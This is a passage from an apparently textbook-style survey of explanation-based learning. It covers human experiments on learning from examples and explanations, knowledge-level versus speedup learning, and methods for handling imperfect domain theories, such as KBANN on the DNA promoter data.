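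All 52 students first read about one potlatch without any background. They learned, for example, that the host gave away blankets and canoes and that the guests came in through the north gate. They then answered 16 yes-or-no questions, read a second passage and answered the questions again. The second passage was different for each group of 13:

- One group read about another potlatch with the same details.
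- Another read about a potlatch with different details, such as the gate the guests used.
- A third read about a potlatch with different details and learned why people behaved as they did. The host was competing with a rival for a family title, and the more he gave away, the higher his status became.
- The last group read a general description of potlatches, with the same kind of background.

The questions covered features that the background could explain and features that were customs or incidental details. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the second passage. Guessing would average 50 percent.

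| Feature | Same details | Different details | Different details and background | General description and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential, with a reason (the host gains status) | 54 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 54 → 77 | 52 → 87 |
| Variable, with a reason (which valuables he gives) | 44 → 46 | 48 → 48 | 54 → 81 | 50 → 77 |
| Essential, but only a custom (the host looks at the guests before the dancing) | 77 → 81 | 75 → 69 | 73 → 65 | 88 → 65 |
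| Variable and incidental (which gate the guests use) | 29 → 27 | 29 → 81 | 33 → 58 | 13 → 39 |

Students who saw a second example with different details learned that the gate didn't matter, as similarity-based learning would predict, but they learned little about the purpose of the ceremony. Students who received the background improved greatly on the features it explained. They improved less on the incidental details than students who saw a different example without background, perhaps because they were attending to the reasons instead. No group improved much on the customs, and three did worse, which Ahn and Brewer had not predicted.

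The background made some of the questions easy. For example, the passage had practically told students whether people would think more highly of the host after the ceremony. A question about whether the host's wife would be pleased if he gave away the family's drums is a better test, because students had to apply the reason to a new object.

Ahn, Brewer and Mooney (1992), in *Schema acquisition from a single example*, found significant explanation-based learning only when students actively used the background information they had learned during the experiment. Once a rule is in an EBL program's domain theory, the program can use it in any proof, whereas a person may read a fact and never connect it with the example.

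### Knowledge that falls short of a proof

People often know what tends to affect an outcome without being able to prove what will happen. In *The Influence of Prior Theories on the Ease of Concept Acquisition* (1989), Pazzani and Schulenburg studied how people learn with this weaker knowledge. They showed 88 students photographs of an adult or a child stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloons were small or large, and yellow or purple.

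Some students predicted whether the person in each photograph could inflate the balloon. Others saw the same photographs but decided whether each was an "alpha", a meaningless label. After each answer, the students turned the page over to see whether they were right. In each task, half the students had to learn an "and" rule, that the balloon must be small and yellow, and the other half an "or" rule, that the person must be an adult or must be stretching the balloon.

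Psychology textbooks said that "and" rules are easier to learn. The table shows the average number of the last trial on which students made a mistake:

| Rule | Deciding what is an "alpha" | Predicting who can inflate the balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| Adult or stretching | 30.8 | 9.4 |

Psychology textbooks held that people learn "and" concepts more easily than "or" concepts. This was true when students looked at photographs of people with balloons and learned which ones were "alphas", a label that meant nothing to them. They learned "small and yellow" more easily than "adult or stretching the balloon". The order reversed when students instead had to predict whether the balloon would inflate, a task where they could use what they knew about balloons. Students in both tasks saw the same photographs, so the reversal can't be due to age and stretching being easier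 to notice than size and color.

These results also count against a purely explanation-based account, which would predict learning from one example. The students knew that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching makes a balloon easier to inflate. They could not deduce from this whether either condition was enough or both were necessary, so they needed examples.

Pazzani and Schulenburg's program POSTHOC learns in the same way. If its first example is an adult inflating a stretched balloon, it may form the hypothesis that adults can inflate balloons. If a child then inflates a stretched balloon, it adds stretching as an alternative condition. If an adult instead fails to inflate an unstretched balloon, it revises the hypothesis so that adults can inflate only stretched ones. When its knowledge doesn't apply, as with alphas, it compares features instead. Over 200 runs in each condition,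 POSTHOC reproduced the main differences between the groups of students.

### Explaining to oneself

Education researchers have studied a related effect, in which students learn more when they explain material to themselves. "Explain" has its ordinary meaning here, so a student's reason for a step does not have to be a proof.

In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students talking aloud as they studied worked examples in physics. The students who later solved more problems had explained the examples to themselves more. This could mean that stronger students explain more. But in a 1994 experiment, Chi's group asked some students to explain a biology text as they read it, and those students learned more than others who read it twice.

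Kurt VanLehn, Randolph Jones and Chi modeled the physics students with a program called Cascade. It tries to derive each line of a worked example from its physics rules. When it fails, it uses more general, less reliable knowledge to propose a rule to fill the gap. On this account, explaining helps mainly because it exposes gaps that other students overlook. Cascade is therefore closer to ODYSSEUS, the medical apprentice program that looked for missing knowledge, than to explanation-based generalization (EBG), which assumes that the learner can already complete the proof.

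A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain and students who were not. The average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, this puts the average prompted student ahead of about 71 percent of unprompted students. The figure covers many subjects and types of prompt, so it shows that explaining tends to help but not why.

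Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that explaining makes people look for broad patterns, because a good explanation usually presents a case as an instance of something more general. They showed people eight imaginary robots of two types, "glorps" and "drents". Body shape, which was easy to notice, predicted the type of six robots. Whether the feet were pointed or flat predicted the type of all eight, but this was harder to see because every robot's feet had a different shape.

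People who explained why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. Those who described the robots learned more about the details of each one. If explaining only made people pay more attention, it should have helped them learn those details too.

Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, also considered the role of prior knowledge. In their first experiment, 407 students studied eight robots of two types for two minutes. The feet and the antennae each predicted a robot's type perfectly. Some students saw the types labeled "glorp" and "drent". Others saw "outdoor" and "indoor", labels that might suggest that pointed feet are for rough ground.

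Students who had meaningful labels and had to explain them were the most likely to notice the feet. Neither the labels nor the request to explain made a significant difference to this on its own. With the nonsense labels, explaining led more students to notice the antennae instead. Students who explained typically found one pattern and stopped. They were no more likely than the others to find both, and those who had found one were less likely to have found the other.

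This fits the idea that people use background knowledge to decide which features matter. But the students couldn't have deduced from what they knew about robots that outdoor ones have pointed feet, so they still had to find the pattern in the examples. The experiment may underestimate the effect of explaining, since about 60 percent of the students who weren't asked to explain said they had tried to anyway.

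### When explaining gets in the way

Searching for broad patterns can backfire when the patterns have exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own color, so people could memorize which colors went in which category. They could also look for a pattern based on climate. Features that suggested a cold place, such as driving on glaciers, usually belonged to vehicles in one category, and features that suggested a hot place usually belonged to vehicles in the other.

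Half the participants saw ten vehicles that all fit the pattern, while the other half saw ten vehicles of which two broke it. Everyone repeated the set until they classified all ten correctly or had tried 15 times. Among those who saw exceptions, 52 percent of the participants asked to explain each vehicle's category never got all ten right, compared with 25 percent of those who just said what they were thinking. The explainers learned more about climate and less about color, even though only color was fully reliable.

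The experiment was especially hard for people who looked for a pattern, because the exceptions changed on each pass through the set. But Williams and colleagues found the same problem in a second experiment with fixed exceptions, in which 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer for most of the individuals, but names and pictures predicted it for all ten. When there were exceptions, people who explained each individual's behavior made more mistakes than people who expected to explain it later, and they were still making more on the exceptions in the fifth pass.

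This differs from the error an EBL program makes when its domain theory is wrong. These people had no theory that implied the pattern, but kept looking for one despite repeated evidence against the pattern.

### What infants learn from impossible events

EBL has also influenced research on how babies learn about objects. In 2017 the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and DeJong proposed that infants learn physical rules in three steps. They notice that similar events have different outcomes, use what they know about objects to look for a feature that would explain the difference, and check the resulting rule against further examples.

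For example, infants usually don't understand until about 12.5 months that a cover must be at least as tall as an object to hide it. In a 2008 study, Su-hua Wang and Baillargeon taught this to nine-month-olds with two or three pairs of events, in which a tall cover hid an object and a short one did not. The infants then looked longer when events with new objects broke the rule. When experimenters removed the contrast between outcomes, infants did not learn the rule.

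This is faster than ordinary development, but it takes more than the single example that EBG needs. The rules also stay tied to one type of event. Infants understand at 3.5 months that height matters when an object goes behind a screen, but they don't apply this to containers until about 7.5 months, or to covers until about 12 months.

The rival account is statistical learning, in which infants pick up regularities just by seeing them repeated. Infants as young as two months look longer at a sequence of shapes that breaks a familiar pattern, although no physical principle explains the pattern.

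To separate the two kinds of learning, Wang showed infants a regular pattern that was physically impossible (*Regularity detection and explanation-based learning jointly support learning about physical events in early infancy*). A hand lowered a cover over a rigid object 16 centimeters tall. A cover 6.5 centimeters tall hid the object completely, while one 18 centimeters tall left the bottom of the object showing. An experimenter created these effects by secretly moving the object through a hole in the stage.

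After three pairs of these events, the infants saw two tests. In the first experiment, both covers hid the object. This was normal for the tall cover, but it broke the pattern the infants had seen. In the second experiment, the object remained partly visible under both covers, so the short cover broke the pattern. Each experiment tested 16 infants at each age. The table shows how long they looked on average:

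| Experiment and age | Outcome that broke the pattern | Outcome that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| First, 3.5 months | 38.7 s | 27.7 s |
| First, 6.5 months | 21.6 s | 21.8 s |
| Second, 3.5 months | 36.0 s | 22.9 s |
| Second, 6.5 months | 21.1 s | 23.6 s |

The younger infants noticed the change, but the older ones apparently did not. Wang suggests that the younger infants simply learned the pattern, while the older ones tried to explain it, found that it contradicted what they knew about objects, and did not learn it.

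The older infants may instead have been bored. A trial could not end until an infant had looked for at least 16 seconds, and the older infants looked only about five seconds longer, which left little room for a difference to appear. But Wang showed some 6.5-month-olds beforehand that the object could shrink and stretch, which made the strange events possible, and these infants noticed when the pattern changed. In another experiment, 3.5-month-olds whom Wang had prompted to notice the impossibility missed the change, as the older infants had. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain both results, although looking times can't directly show that an infant is constructing an explanation.

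## What explaining an example can and cannot teach

The students who read about the savings club already knew about prices, saving and trust, so in principle they could have invented the club themselves. Similarly, a program that uses explanation-based generalization (EBG) could in principle derive every rule it learns from its existing knowledge, without seeing an example. Ellman therefore asks whether these programs can learn anything they do not already know.

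### Why the rule is not new

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them by logic. Suppose a program with domain theory *T* learns the rule "if *C*(*x*) then *G*(*x*)", where *G* is the target concept and *C* stands for the operational conditions. Two steps show that this rule was in the deductive closure of *T* all along:

1. The generalized explanation proves *G*(*x*) from *T* and *C*(*x*), whatever *x* is.
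2. Therefore *T* alone implies that if *C*(*x*) then *G*(*x*).

The training example appears in neither step. The stacking theory would imply the rule about end tables even if the red box had never existed, so adding the rule to the theory does not let the program prove anything it could not have proved before.

Mitchell and colleagues accept this point but consider it somewhat misleading. Someone who knows the legal moves of chess and how to recognize checkmate knows, in principle, everything about the game, because even the best strategy follows from the rules. But nobody can play perfectly from the rules alone, because working out what they imply takes far more time and memory than anyone has. A learned strategy can therefore be valuable even though it follows from the rules.

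A rule that adds nothing logically can still greatly affect how quickly proofs are found. Tadepalli and Natarajan, in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, describe a 1992 result by Subramanian and Hunter showing that adding a single redundant rule to a theory can make proofs exponentially slower to find, even if the rule is quick to check. In another of their examples, one redundant rule makes the search exponentially faster.

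### New knowledge or faster answers

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, distinguishes learning something new from learning to use existing knowledge faster. Allen Newell, one of Soar's designers, introduced the idea of a knowledge level, at which a system is described by what it knows and wants, without considering how it works inside. If a monkey wants some hanging bananas and knows that it could reach them from a chair, an observer can predict that it will push the chair under them without knowing whether it reasons this out or acts from habit.

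At the knowledge level, a system knows everything that follows logically from its knowledge. It has learned at this level if its later knowledge settles every question that its earlier knowledge settled and at least one more. If it only answers faster, Dietterich calls the change symbol-level learning.

Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, later restated the test in terms of behavior. Imagine giving a program unlimited time and memory, once before training and once after. If it behaves the same way both times, the training added no knowledge. The table applies this test to three programs:

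| Program | Before the input | Input | After the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking program (EBG) | Can prove which pairs of objects are safe | A safe pair | Gives the same answers faster |
| Prolog | Knows that all men are mortal, but not whether Homer is | "Homer is a man" | Answers that Homer is mortal |
| ID3 (similarity-based) | Has seen a small red square labeled "pretty", and calls everything pretty | A large black square labeled "ugly" | Calls red things pretty and black things ugly |

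Prolog and ID3 both learn at the knowledge level, but Prolog's new answer follows from the facts it already had and those someone added, while ID3's new rule does not follow from its two examples. The examples fit "small things are pretty" just as well, so its choice of color was arbitrary.

Any program that relies on EBG or chunking alone shows only symbol-level learning, and so does the stacking program as long as it keeps its original theory.

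This analysis weakens one of the early arguments for explanation-based learning (EBL). Mitchell and colleagues had presented explanation-based generalization (EBG) as a way to justify generalizations that similarity-based methods could not. Dietterich objects that the two methods have different aims. EBG can justify its rules because the program already contains the answer, while an inductive program has to find it from examples. The objection is strong, because a method that only derives what a theory implies can't determine whether ID3 should choose color or size.

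### Cases that seem to cross the line

LEAP, the apprentice for circuit design, appears to gain knowledge by explaining examples. According to Dietterich, it could produce every legal circuit before training, and afterwards it prefers the kinds of design it has seen people use. It has therefore learned something about which legal circuits are good that its theory did not imply.

LEAP's explanation proves only that the designer's circuit works. The new knowledge comes from a separate assumption, that designers choose good circuits. A version of LEAP that left the choice of design to the user would not need this assumption and would learn only at the symbol level.

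In 1987, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell showed that Soar can also gain knowledge by taking in information from outside and using chunking to store it in long-term memory.

LEX, the integration program that learned by comparing examples, is puzzling in the opposite way, because it made inductive leaps but as a whole only became faster. With unlimited time, it could have solved every solvable integral before it had learned anything. Dietterich explains this by considering separately the part of LEX that stores advice. That part could not judge any step before training but could afterwards, so it learned at the knowledge level even though the whole program did not.

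The same approach helps with chess. Treating a grandmaster as a single system that knew the rules from the start implies that years of study have added no knowledge, which Dietterich finds very unsatisfying. We can instead treat the grandmaster as two systems. One contains the rules and could in principle search every line of play. The other stores patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and its knowledge grows with study.

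The result of the test therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary is tight enough, even a simple memory device counts as learning something new whenever it stores an item. This is a reason to specify the system before asking whether it has learned, but the distinction is still useful. For example, a company that wants its integration program to solve new kinds of problem should test the whole program, while a researcher who wants to know how the program chooses its steps should test the stored advice.

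LEX and LEAP also show that the method of learning does not determine what kind of learning takes place. LEX compared examples but only became faster, while LEAP explained examples and, with an added assumption, learned something new.

Learning at the knowledge level isn't always an improvement. Dietterich imagines a program that generates random sentences and believes any that are consistent with its existing beliefs. Its knowledge grows by the 1986 definition, even though the new beliefs may be false.

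### What an example adds

An example can contribute a fact about one case, evidence about which cases occur, and a hint that shortens the search for a proof.

The stacking program learns the volume and density of one box from the example, but EBG leaves these values out of the general rule. A fact about one case can support a general conclusion if the theory includes a rule for extending it. For example, a determination that nationality fixes language lets us infer the language of all Brazilians from that of one. The program learns nothing from the label "safe", because it can already prove that the box is safe. The label would be informative only if the theory had a false or missing rule.

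**Evidence about which cases occur.** Mitchell and colleagues consider a vision system that must recognize cups from their shape, starting from a description of what cups are for. Without examples, it would have to work out every possible cup design, including many that nobody has ever made. One real cup directs it to a design that exists. The theory of cups does not include which designs exist, so the program gets new information about the world from the example. This information affects which rule the program stores but is not recorded in the rule.

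An example can shorten a program's search for a solution. Ellman illustrates this with the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are about 4.4 billion ways to place the queens, and only 92 of them work. But if a teacher supplies an arrangement, a program can verify it by checking 28 pairs of queens. An example is similarly useful for any problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

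A hint can also influence which solution a program finds, even if it adds nothing to the program's theory. In the light-bulb example from DeJong and Mooney, the hint "try tungsten" makes the program less likely to invent the neon light, although both tungsten and neon lights are consistent with the same physics.

An example usually provides both the evidence and the hint, but a program can use one without the other. DYNAMIC, for instance, used training problems only as evidence.

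### How many solved problems are enough

Tadepalli and Natarajan developed a mathematical theory of learning from solved problems. Their learner could solve any problem by exhaustive search, but this may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A teacher supplies randomly chosen problems with solutions, and from a reasonable number of these the learner must produce a problem solver that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

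The learner chooses from a set of candidate problem solvers, all of them fast. At least one candidate must give the same solutions as the teacher. If the learner picks a candidate that agrees with the teacher on every training problem, the formula that Mahadevan and Tadepalli used for determinations gives a sufficient number of solved problems, *m*:

```
m = (1/ε) × (d × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))
```

As before, *ε* is the acceptable error rate and *δ* is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. An error is now a problem that the teacher can solve but the learner gets wrong, and common problems count for more than rare ones. The quantity *d* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 1,024 candidates *d* is 10. Each time prior knowledge halves the number of candidates, *d* falls by 1 and the learner needs (ln 2)/*ε* fewer problems, or about seven fewer when *ε* is 10 percent.

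Tadepalli and Natarajan tested the theory on the eight-puzzle, using a method Richard Korf published in 1985. The program works through the puzzle in the same stages as Soar, but at each stage it looks up a series of moves in a table.

The method works because a move's effect on a tile depends only on where that tile and the empty cell are. A series of moves that places tile 3 therefore works wherever tiles 4 to 8 are. With a complete table, the program can solve all 181,440 solvable boards without searching.

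The table has a column for each of the eight tiles and the empty cell, and a row for each of the nine positions, which makes 81 entries. The program may or may not have learned each entry, so there are 2^81 possible tables and *d* is 81. If *ε* and *δ* are both 0.1, the formula gives 585 solved problems.

But only 35 of the entries require a series of moves, because a tile that is already in place needs none and a tile can't be in a position that an earlier tile occupies. A learner given this information in advance can use a *d* of 35, which reduces the number of problems from 585 to 266.

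In the experiment, the program needed far fewer training problems than the formula required. After 40 of them, it solved an average of 98.7 percent of new problems, although the formula had allowed for an error rate of 10 percent. The formula has to cover even the least favorable mix of problems, and it doesn't account for one solution filling several entries in the table.

These figures also help explain why a program with a complete theory still benefits from examples. The rules of the eight-puzzle already determine which series of moves work, so the program does not need a teacher to tell it. The solved problems show which entries it needs, so it does not have to search for them.

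The result depends on having a suitable teacher. If the teacher always gave the shortest solution to a random board, one table very likely could not reproduce all the solutions. In the experiment, the teacher reused any series of moves that the program had already learned and searched only for missing ones.

The researchers also gave the program the order in which to place the tiles. Tadepalli and Natarajan point out that without such an order, EBL may not settle on a small set of stored solutions unless it also tests which ones are worth keeping. In 1992, Tom Bylander proved that finding out without examples whether a problem has a suitable order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

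## When the domain theory is wrong, incomplete or too slow

An explanation-based learning (EBL) program treats whatever domain theory it has as correct. The rules of the eight-puzzle form a short, exact and complete theory, but Mitchell and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect so strong a theory for most real-world tasks. They described imperfect theories as incomplete, intractable or inconsistent.

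An incomplete theory can't supply the proof. For example, nobody can prove from economics why one company's shares doubled in a year. Economics can still guide a guess, since the company's cash reserves are a plausible cause and its president's middle initial is not.

An intractable theory, such as the rules of chess, implies the answer, but deriving it takes too long. Chess players instead use rougher theories, such as the idea that a king is safe when many friendly pieces surround it.

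An inconsistent theory leads to contradictory conclusions. The stacking theory is inconsistent because it has two ways to work out what an end table weighs.

### One table with two weights

Suppose an end table has a volume of 6 and a density of 0.5, and someone wants to put a box on it with a volume of 8 and the same density. The theory gives these weights:

```
weight(table2, 5)     end-table rule (default)
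weight(table2, 3)     weight rule, 6 × 0.5
weight(box2, 4)       weight rule, 8 × 0.5
```

The box weighs 4, so it satisfies the learned stacking rule, which requires a weight below 5. But this table weighs only 3, so the heavier box may break it if the table is fragile.

The learned rule keeps the number 5 but drops the fact that it is only a default, since the rule doesn't test the table's volume or density. Using the rule is faster than going back to the original theory but less accurate in this case, because a program that used the theory and preferred measurements to defaults would get the right answer.

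Mitchell and colleagues point out that many theories rely on defaults. If a program explains two examples using different defaults, it may have trouble combining the resulting rules.

### Signs of a faulty theory

A program can't repair its theory until it detects a fault in it. *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (Rajamoney and DeJong, 1987) divides the 1986 categories more finely and matches each fault to the problem it causes when a program tries to build an explanation. The table gives an example of each.

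| Fault | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | The explanation has a gap | Nothing in the theory explains why the shares doubled |
| The theory lacks detail | Several explanations fit, but only one can be true | A liquid collects in a flask, and the theory doesn't say whether alcohol or water boils first |
| A rule is wrong | Two conclusions conflict | A rule adds volume and density instead of multiplying them, so its result conflicts with the scales |
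| An exception is missing | Two conclusions conflict | The end table gets its default weight of 5, although its measurements give 3 |
| The steps are too small | The program runs out of time or memory | The program tries to prove from quantum physics that a box is safe on a table |

The signs don't always identify the fault. A contradiction may mean that the program should delete a rule or add one. Rajamoney and DeJong also note that gaps and inconsistencies may come from the approximations that make a theory fast enough to use.

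Their solution was to have the program run experiments. In the flask example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second, cold container. The program can explain this in three ways, because the vapor might be alcohol, water or both. It can test the liquid, or measure the two boiling points separately, and discard the explanations that don't fit. The result matters because the procedure is worth learning only if it separates the alcohol from the water.

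Rajamoney's earlier work had applied this approach to contradictions caused by missing knowledge, and the 1987 paper describes extending it to the other faults as ongoing research. The approach suits chemistry better than the stock market, where a program can't repeat past events under different conditions.

### The cup with a suitcase handle

Even a consistent and plausible theory can produce a bad rule. From one example of a cup, explanation-based generalization (EBG) derives roughly this rule from the cup theory:

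```
if    x is light
and   x has a handle
and   x has a flat bottom
and   x has a hollow that opens upward
then  cup(x)
```

A small pail with a suitcase handle arching over its opening meets all four conditions in the definition of a cup. DeJong and Mooney explain that adding a requirement that people be able to drink from it is not enough. The program could prove that a person can lift the pail by its handle and, separately, that a person can drink from an open vessel, but it would not detect that nobody can do both at once.

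A more powerful program could check every condition for conflicts with every other. It would spend most of its time proving that unlikely conflicts do not occur. DeJong and Mooney preferred to keep the theory simple and repair a rule when it fails. If someone tries to drink from the pail and can't, the program traces the failure back through its proof:

1. The person could not drink because a hand was in the way.
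2. The hand was there because it was holding the handle.
3. The proof used the handle to show that the pail was liftable.

The program traces the failure to the step from "handle" to "liftable" and rules out the flat bottom and the light weight as causes. It can then add a condition that a hand on the handle must not block the opening.

Tracing saves a lot of searching, but it works only if the program can explain the failure. Here it must know that a hand can block a mouth, which is not in the original cup theory. In 1986 DeJong and Mooney knew of no program that clearly refined its rules in this way. Chien's ARIES followed a year later. It learned from a story that kidnappers should fear witnesses.

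### Giving up accuracy for speed

Hearts has a correct theory that is too slow to use. At the start of a four-player game, a player can't see the other 39 cards, and there are about 84 quadrillion ways to divide them among the three opponents. Proving that a play is best would mean considering every one of these deals and every way the game could continue.

An intractable domain theory is still useful to a learner. Ellman (1989), in *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories*, imagines two students watching a teacher play a card game. Both know which plays are legal, but only one knows that the aim is to avoid points. That student will presumably learn faster, although neither can prove that the teacher's choices are right.

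Ellman's program POLLYANNA uses an intractable theory in a similar way:

1. It starts with a correct theory of the task.
2. It simplifies the theory by making general assumptions, such as that a function has the same value whatever its inputs, or that all possible values of an unknown quantity are equally likely.
3. It tests each simplified theory on a teacher's examples, measuring both its accuracy and the computation it needs.
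4. It uses these measurements to search for a theory that meets given targets for both.

For instance, a program might assume that the card it plays now doesn't affect the points it takes in later tricks. This is false, but it lets the program ignore the rest of the game.

Many of the simplified theories were equivalent to familiar rules of thumb. One for Hearts amounted to getting rid of high cards, and one for job scheduling to putting the job with the earliest deadline first. The theories ranged from fast ones that made many mistakes to slower ones that made few, so a user could choose a different balance of speed and accuracy for each task.

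FOO also approximated advice about Hearts, but a person chose each approximation and nothing checked the result against actual play. Examples support POLLYANNA's rules but don't guarantee them as a proof would. The method also can't correct a false theory, because it assumes that its initial theory is right.

### Learning what the theory leaves out

When a theory has gaps, a program can use similarity-based learning to fill them. Michael Lebowitz's UNIMEM found patterns in the voting records of members of the US Congress, such as Midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them. Patterns it could not explain were more likely to be coincidences.

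Mooney's program IOU ("Induction Over the Unexplained") explains first and looks for patterns in what remains. Suppose it has to recognize the coffee cups that belong to one restaurant, which are all blue. The cup theory explains why they hold coffee but not why they are blue. IOU proceeds as follows:

1. It explains each of the restaurant's cups and keeps the general conditions from the explanations, such as being stable and liftable.
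2. It discards the counterexamples that fail these conditions, because the theory already excludes them.
3. It removes the features that the explanations have accounted for and gives the rest to an ordinary inductive learner, which finds "blue".
4. It joins the two sets of conditions into one definition.

In *Induction Over the Unexplained* (1993), Mooney reports that IOU learned more accurate concepts from fewer examples than induction alone. The inductive learner's task is easier because it is given fewer features and counterexamples. But IOU assumes that the theory is too general. If the theory wrongly rejects one of the restaurant's cups, IOU has no explanation to build on.

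EITHER, which Dirk Ourston and Mooney introduced in 1990, can handle errors in both directions because it changes the theory itself, an approach known as theory revision. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, describe it as a combination of deduction, induction and abduction, or reasoning back to a likely cause. The program takes a theory and a set of classified examples, and looks for the smallest revision that classifies them all correctly:

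1. It applies the theory to every example and separates the mistakes from the correct answers.
2. If the theory wrongly rejects an example, EITHER works out which assumptions would complete the proof. The conditions that need those assumptions may be too strict.
3. If the theory wrongly accepts an example, EITHER looks for a rule that the proof can't do without. That rule may be too loose.
4. It tries deleting the suspect condition or rule.
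5. If the deletion causes new mistakes, it uses the inductive program ID3 to compare the misclassified examples with the others, and learns a new condition or rule from the differences.

EITHER could not just delete the rule about handles, because the theory would then exclude real cups. The program would have to compare the pails with the cups, and might learn that a cup's handle is on the side. This takes more than one example but requires no knowledge of hands and mouths.

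FOCL, from Pazzani and colleagues, builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, always choosing the one that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The candidates include conditions from the domain theory as well as the features of the examples. Choosing conditions from a good theory reduces the search, while FOCL passes over conditions from bad parts of a theory because they separate the examples poorly.

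### Turning rules into a neural network

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a program called KBANN that translates a theory into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. Each conclusion in the theory becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link into that unit. The unit adds up the weights of the conditions that hold, subtracts a threshold, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

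```
output = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − sum))
```

KBANN gives each link a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. For a rule with *P* positive conditions, it sets the threshold to 4 × (*P* − ½). The rule that a cup is an open vessel, stable and liftable has three conditions, so its threshold is 10. If all three hold, the sum is 12 and the output is 0.88, which counts as "yes". If only two hold, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12, which counts as "no". When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN uses a threshold of 2, so any one of them is enough.

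At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds links with near-zero weights from features the rules don't use, and trains the network by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors.

Training can change the theory in ways that are awkward to express as ordinary rules. If the threshold in the cup example falls from 10 to 6, any two of the three conditions are enough. A link whose weight started near zero can become important, and one that started at 4 can lose its influence. But the trained network no longer consists of rules that an expert can read and criticize, which was one of the main attractions of a domain theory.

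### Finding promoters in DNA

The best-known test of these methods came from molecular biology. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA before the start of a gene, where the enzyme that copies the gene attaches. Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1990) made the test data available to other researchers in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*. The data consist of 106 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, each 57 letters long, and half of them contain promoters.

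Noordewier also wrote a theory of 14 rules based on the biological literature. A promoter had to match one of four patterns about 35 letters before the start of the gene, one of four patterns about 10 letters before it, and one of four patterns for the DNA's "conformation", or shape.

As written, the theory rejected all 106 sequences. Only 53 of them lacked promoters, so its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing. EBG could not have learned anything from these data because the theory could not explain any of the promoters.

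The researchers tested each learning method by training it on 105 sequences and asking it to classify the one left out, then repeating this for every sequence. Harley and colleagues list the results:

| Method | What it used | Errors out of 106 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | Theory and examples | 4 | 3.8% |
| Neural network with backpropagation | Examples | 8 | 7.5% |
| O'Neill's method | A biologist's hand-built patterns | 12 | 11.3% |
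| Nearest neighbor | The three most similar examples | 13 | 12.3% |
| ID3 | Examples | 19 | 17.9% |

Although the theory was useless by itself, adding it halved the neural network's errors. The difference was only four sequences. If two equally good methods disagreed on four sequences, one or the other would get all four right by chance one time in eight. Towell and Shavlik found the advantage statistically significant over repeated runs, but all the runs used the same 106 sequences.

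KBANN's benefit was clearer when examples were scarce. With small training sets, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, but with 80 examples the difference was only about four points. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to come that close to its own.

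KBANN also did better than other programs that used the theory. After training on 80 sequences, it had an error rate of 7.5 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for FOCL, which could use the theory only after a slight modification. KBANN's error rate was at least five percentage points lower than EITHER's throughout. Part of that gap came from the underlying learning methods, since EITHER relied on ID3, which did poorly on these data even without a theory. But KBANN also removed a larger share of its underlying method's errors than EITHER removed of ID3's.

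### How much the promoter theory knew

The domain theory for DNA promoters rejected every promoter, yet it could still help to find them. Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* investigated how, without training anything. Ortega removed the conformation rules, which had weak biological support, and allowed a fixed number of mismatches in each remaining pattern.

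| Version of the theory | Promoters missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 0 | 50.0% |
| No conformation rules | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| One mismatch allowed | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| Two mismatches allowed | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| Three mismatches allowed | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| Four mismatches allowed | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

The theory had most of the right letters in the right places, but it failed because it required a promoter to match all of them, and real promoters usually lack a few. KBANN's training could correct this by lowering thresholds, as in the cup example.

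The 93.4 percent figure is somewhat optimistic, since Ortega found the best number of mismatches by looking at all 106 sequences. Earlier learning experiments had also helped to show that the conformation rules could be dropped. But when Ortega had a program choose the number of mismatches from just 10 training sequences, it still classified 88.7 percent of new ones correctly. With 85 training sequences, it reached 92.5 percent.

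Koppel, Segre and Feldman (1994), in *Getting the Most from Flawed Theories*, similarly replaced "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, so that each example gets a score for how nearly the theory can prove it. According to Ortega, this method classified 92.5 percent of the promoter data correctly without revising the rules, once the researchers had set the cutoff to accept the right proportion of sequences. Koppel and colleagues also used the scores to identify theories so flawed that a program would do better to discard them and learn from the examples alone.

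### What a bad theory costs

Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter theory to see how much damage KBANN could tolerate. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm. Even with one for every two original conditions, KBANN still beat a network with no theory. Adding random rules also made little difference, but mainly because they rarely applied.

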